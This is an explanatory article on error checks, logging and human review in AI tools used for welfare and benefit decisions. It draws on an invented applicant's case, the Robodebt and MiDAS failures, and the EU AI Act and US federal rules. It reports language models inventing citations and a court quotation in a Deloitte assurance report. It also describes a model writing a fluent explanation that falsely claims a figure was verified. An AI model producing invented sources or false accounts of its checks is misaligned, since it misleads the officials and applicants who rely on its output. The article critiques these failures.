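# Self-auditing in AI decision tools: error checks, logs and human review before a decision

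## Where an AI decision tool can go wrong

An AI decision tool is software that uses a statistical or language model to produce a score, recommendation or analysis as the basis for a decision about a case. Insurers, banks, employers and welfare agencies use such tools. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank loan to describe how they are usually built. Developers run a learning algorithm on records of which past customers repaid their loans. This produces a model, which the bank uses to estimate each new applicant's chance of repayment and decide who gets a loan.

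An AI decision tool can be wrong without anyone noticing, so its builders may add a self-audit, which consists of checks the tool runs on its own data, analysis and output, and records that let other people repeat them. Much of this is old bookkeeping practice, such as counting what goes in and what comes out, and keeping records. What to count depends on where errors arise, which is easiest to see in a single tool.

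### One tool, from pay slip to letter

The example in this section is an invented state agency that pays a monthly food benefit to low-income households. It receives 10,000 applications a month, and an AI decision tool assesses each one before a caseworker decides. Similar tools exist. In *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Blake describes Michigan software that checks food-benefit cases for likely errors before staff approve them, and a Nevada system that scores possible errors by risk so that staff can start with the riskiest. Officials in both states say that staff still make the decisions.

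One of the 10,000 applicants is Marta Ruiz Delgado, who is also invented. She is a home-care aide with two children and earns $1,600 a month. The limit for a household of three is $2,800, so she qualifies.

The first stage is collection. The tool turns the image of her pay slip into text, capturing the amount but missing the pay period. It then defaults to weekly pay and computes 1,600 × 52 ÷ 12, or $6,933 a month. Caetano and colleagues point out that a bank manager would question an applicant whose income looked unreasonably high or low. Software checks for this only if someone has instructed it to. Data from outside sources can also be wrong without any visible error. If the tool requests the last 30 days of data from a wage register but misspells the name of the date filter, the register may ignore the filter, return years of wages and still report success. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement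 to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses the term silent API failure for a response that looks successful but does not answer the request (an API is the interface through which one program requests data from another).

Next the tool matches each application to the wage register by surname and date of birth. Marta applied as Ruiz Delgado, but her employer registered her as Ruiz. The programmer wrote the merge to keep only people who appear in both tables, so it drops 300 of the 10,000 applications, including hers. She phones after a month, and a clerk re-enters her as Ruiz. The tool then matches her to a different Marta Ruiz, who has the same date of birth and owns two cars.

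*Data linkage in medical research* distinguishes missed matches, which leave two records of one person unlinked, from false matches, which link records of two people. Typing mistakes, changed surnames and empty fields cause missed matches, according to *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*. Having two surnames is a particular hazard because, as *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage* explains, most methods for standardizing names come from English-language settings and work less well elsewhere. In the Indian state of Telangana, false matches in a welfare system reportedly attributed assets such as cars to the wrong people, who then lost their benefits (Amnesty International, 2024).

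At the cleaning stage, a rule deletes duplicates by counting two people with the same surname, address and birth date as one. Marta's twins match on all three, so the tool counts her household of three as a household of two, which has a lower income limit.

The tool then estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely it is that a household does not qualify. The developers trained the model on closed cases, and one column in those files showed whether the household held a benefit card. The agency issues cards only after it approves someone, so a missing card predicted denial almost perfectly in the old files. The model came to depend on it, even though first-time applicants never have a card. The training data contained information that does not exist at the time of the decision, a problem practitioners call leakage. It is hard to spot because tests on the old files include the same column,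 which makes the model appear highly accurate. The training target can also mislead. Past denials show what earlier caseworkers did, which is only a stand-in for who was ineligible. Caetano and colleagues list poor stand-ins of this kind among the standard design risks.

Marta's score is 0.93. A language model then writes an explanation for the caseworker, stating that income of $6,933 exceeds the limit and that the wage register confirms the amount, but no step of the program compared the two figures. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, give a similar example from business data. According to the written rationale, the analysis left out trial accounts, but the query that ran included them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) uses the term "fail-plausible" for this behavior, in which a language model turns an error from an earlier step into fluent, fitting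 but false text.

The last stage is the human decision. The caseworker has sixty files that day, sees a high score with a reason that fits it, and confirms the denial in under a minute without opening the pay slip, which was one click away. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine failed to flag. The law professor Michele Gilman warns in Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) that reviewers will defer too much to AI systems unless they know the systems' limits.

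Some of these steps were reasonable given their inputs, such as assigning a high score to an income of $6,933. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) calls a step a cascade error when it is reasonable in itself but inherits a wrong result from an earlier step. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), developers usually need to put a control in a different part of the system from the one where people notice the harm. In Marta's case, the harm appears in the denial letter, but the repair belongs in the pay-slip reader. A wrong default in that software can affect more people than a careless clerk would, because it applies to every applicant whose employer prints the same kind of slip.

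### Crashes, silent errors and misuse

Some errors stop the program. A file is missing, or a birth date reads 31 February, and the run ends with an error message. This is a nuisance and it delays payments, but nobody receives a wrong decision because of it. Marta's errors were silent errors: wrong results that look normal and come with no warning. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, use the term in this sense for computations that run successfully and give plausible but incorrect output. A user cannot simply be more alert. By the definition in *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017), a silent failure gives no signal that a user could recognize without already knowing something about the application. (Older engineering texts can confuse here. Avizienis et al., in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, reserve "silent failure" for a system that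 delivers nothing at all, and call an undetected fault in the service an "unsignaled failure".)

Much of self-auditing is making the tool flag errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. One line of code that stops the run when 10,000 applications go in and only 9,700 come out would have saved Marta a month.

Data misuse is the use of data for a purpose, by a person or in a way that the law or the stated rules do not allow. It differs from data error because the data may be correct. For example, a caseworker might open a former partner's file to find an address, or an analyst might feed medical notes into the score when applicants supplied them only to be excused from a work requirement. An accuracy test would not detect either case. Misuse does not require malice. Avizienis et al. distinguish between mistakes, deliberate bad decisions and malicious acts, and the analyst, who only wanted a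 better score, belongs in the second group. Error and misuse can also occur together, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts by a method that was both often wrong and unlawful.

Neither term covers fraud by an applicant, although a discrepancy found by a tool can easily look like fraud. West Virginia's food-benefit rules distinguish between an agency's error, a household's honest error and an intentional violation. A mismatch between two income figures cannot by itself show which of the three occurred.

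### Counting what a check catches

Suppose that 500 of the tool's 10,000 results in one month are wrong, and that an automatic check looks at all of them.

| | Result is wrong | Result is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check gives a warning | 400 | 190 | 590 |
| Check gives no warning | 100 | 9,310 | 9,410 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The check catches 400 of the 500 real errors, so its detection rate, the share of real errors it catches, is 80 percent. It also raises 190 false alarms, which are warnings about something that is correct. Caseworkers then go through the cases, correct the 400 errors and find 30 of the 100 that came without a warning. The remaining 70 are escaped errors, which have passed every check and reach the decision.

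Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a check like this, because one that never gave a warning would still be right in 9,500 of 10,000 cases. Correct results also far outnumber wrong ones, so even a low rate of false warnings matters. This check warns about only 2 percent of correct results, yet almost a third of its warnings are false. If it warned about 10 percent of correct results, it would give 950 false warnings alongside the 400 real ones, and caseworkers might well stop reading them.

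The 30 extra catches are based on the assumption that caseworkers look at something the automatic check did not use. A caseworker who reads only the tool's summary will see $6,933 there and miss what the tool missed. How much an added check helps depends heavily on whether it is independent, meaning that its misses are not tied to those of the check before it.

In practice the agency does not know which cases belong in the "result is wrong" column. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that the truth about a decision may emerge months later or never. The agency therefore has to estimate the number of wrong results by re-examining a random sample by hand, including cases that raised no warning. It also has to decide what counts as wrong. The US government judges states on food benefits by a payment error rate that leaves out people whom a state wrongly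 rejected, according to the Brookings Institution analysis that Daily Press cites. An agency that tuned its checks to that rate could improve its figures without ever looking for people like Marta. Blake reports that Michigan has not disclosed how often its tool raises a false alarm by flagging a correct case.

### Checks, records and gates

A self-audit that could have helped her has three parts. The automatic checks include data unit tests, which are executable rules that a batch of data must pass before anyone uses it, such as "no missing birth dates" or "every income has a pay period". Other checks compare totals. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* gives one for the ignored filter: the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that do not must equal the total number of records. If the wage register ignores the condition,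 both queries return every record, and the sum is twice the total.

Lineage is the record of where a piece of data came from and every change made to it. For Marta's income, it would include the image of the slip, the text the software extracted, the weekly default and the multiplication. Solozobov would add the model version, the thresholds in force and any case in which a person overruled the tool. He also notes that a log may hold enough to replay a decision but too little to judge it. Running the same program on the same slip would produce $6,933 again without showing whether that figure is right. Dutta and Moharir stress that even a valid trace of a computation does not guarantee that the underlying data are complete, fair or suitable for the decision.

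The third part is the gate, a point where work stops until a named check or person approves it. There the agency can let a result through, block it or send it to someone more senior. How well the gate works depends on the reviewer. Human review can be what Solozobov calls substantive or ceremonial, and it is impossible to tell which from the log alone. Review is more likely to be ceremonial when approval takes only a click. Requiring the caseworker to type in the pay period from the slip at least makes it harder to approve a result without looking.

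### Before the letter goes out

Until the decision takes effect, the agency can correct an error in minutes because it has the slip, the register and the software in one place. Afterwards, Marta must notice from a letter that a figure is wrong, work out where it came from and prove the error, while the benefit goes unpaid.

West Virginia Office of Inspector General's *Decision of State Hearing Officer* (2025) shows the effects of a misread pay period, though the mistake was a caseworker's and no AI was involved. A household renewing its food benefit in early 2023 correctly reported wages paid twice a month. The agency recorded $1,330.40 a month; the hearing officer later calculated $3,059.92. The agency overpaid the household for eleven months, then demanded $6,639 back. It inflated the debt by treating the wages as paid every two weeks, which makes 26 payments a year instead of 24. The household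 pointed this out at a hearing in December 2024, about 21 months after the first mistake. The officer ordered a new calculation but upheld the duty to repay, because the rules allow the agency to recover money it overpaid through its own error.

Many people never get as far as a hearing. For years the US Social Security Administration paid one benefit early when the first of the month fell on a weekend or holiday. Its system then counted the early payment as savings and cut people off for having too much. Weil and Rieke write in *How an SSI eligibility system wrongfully terminated benefits* that this happened to thousands of people, most of whom had difficulty realizing there was an error. Proving an error may not be enough either. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* describes a widow in Telangana who had waited more than seven years for her food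 ration. Officials accepted that the system was wrong about her but refused her on another ground.

Every false alarm in a check made before the decision can delay help for a household that qualifies, which is a reason to measure false alarms as carefully as error detection. But that delay ends when someone reviews the case, while a wrong denial lasts until the applicant gets it overturned.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

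Investigations of failed systems can show that a particular chain of errors happened and who could have stopped it, but not how often such chains occur, because nobody investigates the systems that worked or the failures that stayed hidden. Legal texts specify what an agency must record or review, but they are not evidence that it complies or that compliance helps. Theoretical results about layers of checks are exact, but they depend on assumptions, such as the checks being independent, that a real office may not meet.

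Detection rates come mostly from experiments. The experimenter plants the errors or already has the right answers, and can therefore fill in the whole table above. However, the material is artificial, and the reviewers often know they are being tested. Field studies cover real caseworkers with real workloads, but the true number of errors is usually unknown and several things tend to change at once. Surveys record what people say they do. If a manager answers that staff review every case, that describes the rule, but staff may not always follow it.

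## What investigations of failed systems found

Marta's denial began when software filled a gap in her income data with an assumption. Two real agencies made a similar mistake with far more people, one in Australia's Robodebt scheme and the other in Michigan's MiDAS fraud-detection system. In a third case, a consulting firm hired to check an Australian welfare system delivered a report that cited nonexistent books.

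### Robodebt: a year's wages divided by 26

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. Recipients declared their earnings every fortnight, and the law tied each fortnight's benefit to what they had earned in it. The tax office held only what employers had reported, often one sum for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system spread the annual sum evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the average with what the person had declared. If the average was higher and the person could not explain why, the department demanded money back.

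Daniel, an invented worker, has a job from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight, or A$26,000 in total. He then loses the job and claims a benefit for the 13 fortnights from January to June, truthfully declaring no earnings. In this example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (the real rules are more complicated). His employer gives the tax office one figure for the year, as employers were free to do. The system divides that A$26,000 by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.

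| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | A$150 |
| False overpayment | none | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayment comes to A$5,850, and a 10 percent penalty brings the bill to A$6,435, although Daniel owes nothing. Averaging also understates what he earned before January, but he claimed no benefit in those months, so the two errors do not cancel out.

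Comparing totals would have caught Marta's missing application, but it does not help here, because twenty-six fortnights at A$1,000 add up to exactly the A$26,000 on file. Only the timing is wrong, and someone has to check dated evidence, such as pay slips, to see that. Averaging gives the right answer for a person with steady wages all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the method for the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation that it suits students especially badly, because the tax year and the academic year do not line up.

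Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, officers looked at evidence that showed dates. According to an overview by the royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of inquiry, a mismatch with tax data was then only a reason to open a file (reprinted by the law blog barnoldlaw in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). Staff opened about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more specific payment details. The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* records that the department then dropped the requirement for an officer to verify income by hand.

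Under the new scheme, recipients had to do the work. Some had to document wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep pay slips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year.

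If a person didn't reply, the system averaged their earnings. Many letters went to old addresses because the supposed debts were years old. People who did reply could still have their earnings averaged, because the website asked them to confirm their employer and the amount earned. Daniel would have confirmed the A$26,000, since it is correct, and nothing on the screen would have warned him that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online version.

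### Five years of warnings

In 2014, before the scheme began, the department compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand. Just over 95 percent of them differed, according to an official summary of the Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The figure does not show how large the differences were or in which direction they ran, so it is not the share of people who owed nothing. This was the kind of trial a self-audit should include, but development went ahead despite the clear result.

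Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, warned in the same year that averaging might be inconsistent with it. Officials then removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from a draft brief to the minister. The version that later went to Cabinet stated that the way of assessing income would not change. In a mid-2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60 percent did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than the budget plans had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager decided not to pass it on.

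Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisors in early 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly, and a year later she wrote to the head of the department. From December 2016, newspapers reported many debts that were demonstrably wrong. In the Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations*, a Senate committee recommended that the department suspend the program and reassess every averaged debt. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals cancelled individual debts because an average alone cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Lost appeals are among the easiest ways for an agency to learn about its own errors, but the overview on barnoldlaw describes how the department complied with each ruling only for the person concerned and went on averaging for everyone else. It could do this more easily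 because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

The department's public statistics could not have exposed the problem. The department reported that about 80 percent of its first letters had ended in a debt, and critics called the remainder a 20 percent error rate. Both sides counted a debt as correct once the system had raised it, so Daniel's debt would have been in the 80 percent.

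Outside scrutiny also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in April 2017 that the system's business rules reflected the law and that it raised accurate debts from the available information. Officials had first withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman and then handed it over with a false explanation. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. The Ombudsman's approach was weak even without the deception, because software can follow its rules perfectly and still produce a debt like Daniel's.

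In 2017 the responsible minister brought back a manual step before the system could average anyone's income. The minister's department still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 percent of debts over the next three financial years, according to the summary from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The manual step controlled when averaging happened but did not change the method, and a person could still average the annual figure when no better evidence arrived.

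In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice said the law did not permit the government to raise debts from income averages alone. Officials never had the draft finalized, and the government did not address the problem until two court cases forced it to. Its most senior legal adviser confirmed the problem in September 2019, and in November the government stopped the practice, five years after its own lawyers first raised the question. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the department used it, neither gave accurate results nor complied with the law.

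The scheme had plenty of checks, but nobody had to act on the 2014 trial, the pilot or the tribunal's rulings before the next batch of letters went out.

### MiDAS: fraud findings without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency also averaged people's wages and used the results to accuse them of fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology, and covered cases as old as 2007. The system looked for signs that people had claimed benefits dishonestly, issued findings of fraud and demanded repayment. The state added a 400 percent fine, which brought the bills to about five times the original benefit, as Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports. Michigan could then collect the money from wages and tax refunds, according to testimony before the Maryland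 General Assembly.

The agency had quarterly wage figures, but people claim unemployment benefits weekly. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and is then laid off. Averaging those wages over the quarter gives $500 a week, even for the seven weeks in which this person truthfully reported no work. The result would have been a debt in Australia, but in Michigan it was a finding of fraud, which implies a deliberate lie, something averaged wages cannot show.

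Undark also reports that lawsuits allege a second faulty assumption. When an employer reported that a worker had quit, which rules out benefits, the system allegedly accepted this even if the employer had laid the worker off.

In 2016 the agency and the US Department of Labor reviewed part of the caseload. According to Michigan Building Trades (2017), a union newspaper, the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, the state had reviewed 22,427 of them, and 20,965 of those turned out not to be fraudulent. The 93 percent error rate usually quoted for MiDAS is the share of reviewed accusations that were wrong. The matching figure in the table for Marta's agency is 32 percent, or 190 false warnings out of 590. The 93 percent figure does not measure how much real fraud the system missed, and it does not apply to every case MiDAS handled, because the 2016 review concentrated on those the computer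 had decided alone.

The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent, even though staff had been involved. Human involvement may have cut the error rate, but this comparison cannot show that it did, because nobody assigned cases to staff at random and the two groups may have differed from the start.

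In 72 percent of the reversals, the original finding had depended on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. An employee's review of the same averaged wages was not an independent check. In another 15 percent, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. It could have tried to contact the claimant before making an accusation. In 5 percent, or roughly 340 cases, it found that there had been no overpayment. The agency itself states that a fraud decision requires an overpayment, so a data unit test that blocked any fraud finding with an overpayment of zero would have stopped these cases if the recorded amount was correct.

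The agency reversed some cases without establishing that the person was innocent. It reversed the averaging cases unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers were often slow to cooperate. Some of the people cleared may have worked in weeks they had not declared, without the agency ever having evidence of it.

The final review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people who had not appealed, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The state reversed about 44,000 of these cases, began refunding $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least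 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). When people did appeal, the fraud finding was upheld in only 8 percent of cases.

Those appeals also alerted outsiders to the problem. According to the Maryland testimony, unemployment lawyers noticed a sharp rise in them while the agency was still praising the system. Bridge Michigan credits Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants, with exposing the flaws; the next governor put him in charge of the agency. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that after the first review, US Representative Sander Levin demanded that the state re-examine every automated finding. The computer had decided cases on its own for 22 months, and the state needed two more years to finish reviewing them.

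Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a federal suit in February 2017. The agreement made permanent the changes the agency had introduced after switching off automatic fraud findings, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). In a separate case, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022), benefit recipients argued that the state had violated their right to due process. The court ruled 4–3 that people can claim damages from the state for such violations if the law offers them no other remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). A $20 million settlement followed. By then the people affected had waited nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

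### An assurance report with invented sources

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the software behind the Targeted Compliance Framework worked as the law and the department's policy required. The framework applies to people who must meet certain obligations in return for their benefits. Deloitte's report is dated 4 July 2025.

Deloitte said in a letter, which the Department of Finance has released, that just before delivery the team used language models to shorten a summary of the Amato case, one of the two that ended Robodebt, and to complete and format the citations. The finished report cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote and an article by Carolyn Adams that does not appear to exist. It also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025).

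Accounting Times reports that Chris Rudge, who studies welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors because some of the invented work was attributed to colleagues. Rudge alerted the media, and a journalist's questions reached the department on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. Rudge thought misquoting the judge was more serious than the false references, and told Newsday that the report had misstated the law to a government that relied on it.

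Checking the references would have taken very little effort. A library catalogue search would have exposed the problem with the Crawford books in minutes. Another reference would have taken slightly more work to check, because it gave a real journal article by Terry Carney the wrong title. In an enquiry included in letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the journalist pointed out that Deloitte had also cited Carney in support of modular software design, while the article argues against overly strict conditions on benefits. Someone would have to open the article to find that error, because a catalogue search would not show it.

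Deloitte has given two different accounts of its review. In the letter of 2 September, it wrote that staff had reviewed the models' output in line with company policy and had corrected some errors but not all. Six weeks later the chief executive apologized, and Deloitte (2025) stated that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". A record of who compared which reference with which source would settle the matter, but neither letter includes one. Deloitte also wrote that it had told the employment department what caused the errors, but the department replied that nobody had mentioned AI.

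The department asked Deloitte to return the last instalment, A$97,587 of the A$440,000 price, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. A new version published on 3 October removed more than a dozen of the errors, according to Region. Deloitte maintains that the corrections do not change its findings. That is plausible for the software analysis, which did not depend on the footnotes, but less convincing for the legal parts, where the footnotes were the evidence.

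There have been similar cases. By June 2026, *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) had listed five occasions when AI errors embarrassed governments, after generated text or citations slipped into official or quasi-official documents.

### Fixed rules and learned models

Only the Deloitte case involved a model that had learned from data. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. It applied coded rules, which stayed in force until a person changed them. Michigan had not published the details of its algorithm when Undark wrote about it, but averaging wages over a quarter is also a fixed rule.

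Anyone who can read a rule can work out in advance whom it will harm, as with Daniel, and one correction fixes the mistake for every future case. The model that gave Marta a score of 0.93 has no line of code that contains its mistake, so her agency would have to find the error by running the model on cases whose right answer it already knew. Even this kind of testing gives limited assurance about a language model's citations, because ten correct references don't guarantee that the eleventh will be correct.

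Much of the rest also applies to learned models. Undated wage data are no more informative when such a model processes them. Past decisions are as poor a training target here as in Marta's agency, because a model trained on MiDAS's fraud findings would learn to flag people for fraud when their wages were uneven. A trial like the one in 2014 would work for any system, because people can compare the system's results with careful manual ones without knowing how the software reached them. The Commission expected more complex AI to make such failures worse because it operates so fast and on such a scale, and because people will find it harder to trace where things went wrong.

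### What case reports leave out

These three cases are known because they went wrong, so they show how checks fail but not how often. The warnings may also look clearer now than they did at the time. Most large projects raise some legal doubts and have some unhappy staff, and nobody has counted how many of those projects turned out fine.

These cases also leave out errors that nobody had the knowledge or a reason to report. People wrongly billed by Robodebt and MiDAS had a reason to complain, but people a tool overpays by mistake have much less reason to report it. In the Deloitte case, the reader who caught the invented references happened to know the supposed authors. An invented reference to an obscure foreign report might have gone unnoticed.

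Even the best-documented numbers apply only to the setting they came from. The 93 percent describes accusations that one system made in one state under one faulty rule, so an agency planning a different tool cannot use it as an estimate. Adding similar cases, such as the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, would not give the agency a usable estimate either.

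## What the law requires a tool to record, and how a usable log is built

Deloitte could have shown how it reviewed its citations by producing a record of who checked each reference against which source. An AI decision tool can keep a similar record automatically for every case. An EU law will soon require some tools to keep part of such a record, while US federal rules leave most of it to each agency.

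### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in the law's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding who gets public benefits. Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as one who develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name, and a deployer as one who uses it. If Marta's agency were in Europe and had bought its tool, the software company would be the provider and the agency would be the deployer.

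Article 10 covers the data providers use to train and test a model. Providers need procedures covering where the data came from, how staff cleaned and labeled it, and what they assume it measures. The data must also be as complete and free of errors as possible. The rule on assumptions should have made Marta's developers ask whether past denials measure ineligibility. But Article 10 does not cover her pay slip, which is input to the finished tool. For input data, Article 26 only requires deployers to ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control it. A pay slip is still relevant if its pay period goes unread, so neither article clearly requires the check that would have helped her.

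Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 12* ties those events to three purposes: spotting risks and major changes, helping the provider follow the product after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it. It prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. This narrow scope is easy to miss, and BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance notes, presents much the same items as the minimum for every high-risk system.

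Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. For biometric identification, a deployer also may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate. The requirement doesn't cover decisions such as denying a food benefit, which one caseworker can make alone.

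Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would often be too short for a benefit agency. The West Virginia household whose wages the agency misread raised the problem about 21 months after the first mistake, and some of the cases MiDAS reopened were six years old.

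The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator, they start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that Annex III systems already on the market before the new date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A European agency that already uses a tool like Marta's could therefore run it unchanged for more than three years before it had to keep these logs.

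These articles set out duties but are not evidence that the duties work. The duties do not bind until December 2027, so nobody can measure their effect before then.

### What US federal agencies must do

The main federal rules are in memo M-25-21 from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. The memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), replaced a Biden-era memo but kept the idea of minimum safeguards. Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both versions to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

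The safeguards apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. Vought presumes this of tools that decide on critical federal benefits, look for benefit fraud or set penalties. For such tools, an agency must:

- test the tool before use
- write an impact assessment, which someone uninvolved in the development then reviews
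- monitor results
- train operators
- provide human oversight
- offer human review and appeals where appropriate
- take feedback from users and the public

Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this or stop using the tool. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing, and small pilot programs are exempt.

None of these seven practices specifies a log of individual decisions. Vought asks agencies to develop processes for traceability "where possible", and elsewhere in the memo defines traceability as the ability to track and audit the datasets an AI uses. An agency could meet that standard without being able to trace one applicant's income figure to its source. The memo also binds only federal agencies, so it would not directly cover a state agency like Marta's, and it gives the public no rights.

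It also does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. The EU definition similarly depends on whether a system infers how to produce its output, and the Act's preamble excludes systems based purely on human-written rules. Robodebt's division by 26 would probably fall outside both sets of requirements, despite the number of people it harmed.

The memo was still in effect in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, interpreted it for hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's view that output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. The minimum practices would then usually not apply to tools that help evaluate applicants. Quinn Anex-Ries of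 the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that such a tool can still strongly influence who gets the job.

Under Vought's memo, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. OPM tries to respect this by arguing that the exemption comes from the official's own justification for the decision, not from the official's presence. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but whether a review was independent depends on what the reviewer did in each case. Marta's caseworker never opened the pay slip, so that review would not have qualified. An agency could show that its reviews were independent only from a log of what its reviewers did, but once it has classified a tool as not high-impact, the memo no longer requires it to test or monitor that tool.

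OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) also gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies so that contracts for language models require compliance with its principles. The policies must include a way for staff to report output that violates those principles. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which William Fischer (2026) issued in August, explains when AI material becomes an official record that an agency may not simply delete. Relying on AI output for a decision may create a record, although using AI does not do so by itself. An audit trail that an employee switches on purely as a memory aid is likely a personal file. Agencies may also destroy "intermediary" records once they have created the next record in the process. If an agency treated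 the text extracted from a pay slip as intermediary, it could delete the record of the step where the pay period was lost.

### Standards that are still drafts

Article 12 leaves open which events to record and in how much detail. Technical standards are supposed to settle this, and the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies for standards on subjects including record keeping and human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. Once the EU has officially listed a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the law. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide by an independent information site, attributes the postponement to the lack of these standards and a shortage of approved bodies to assess products.

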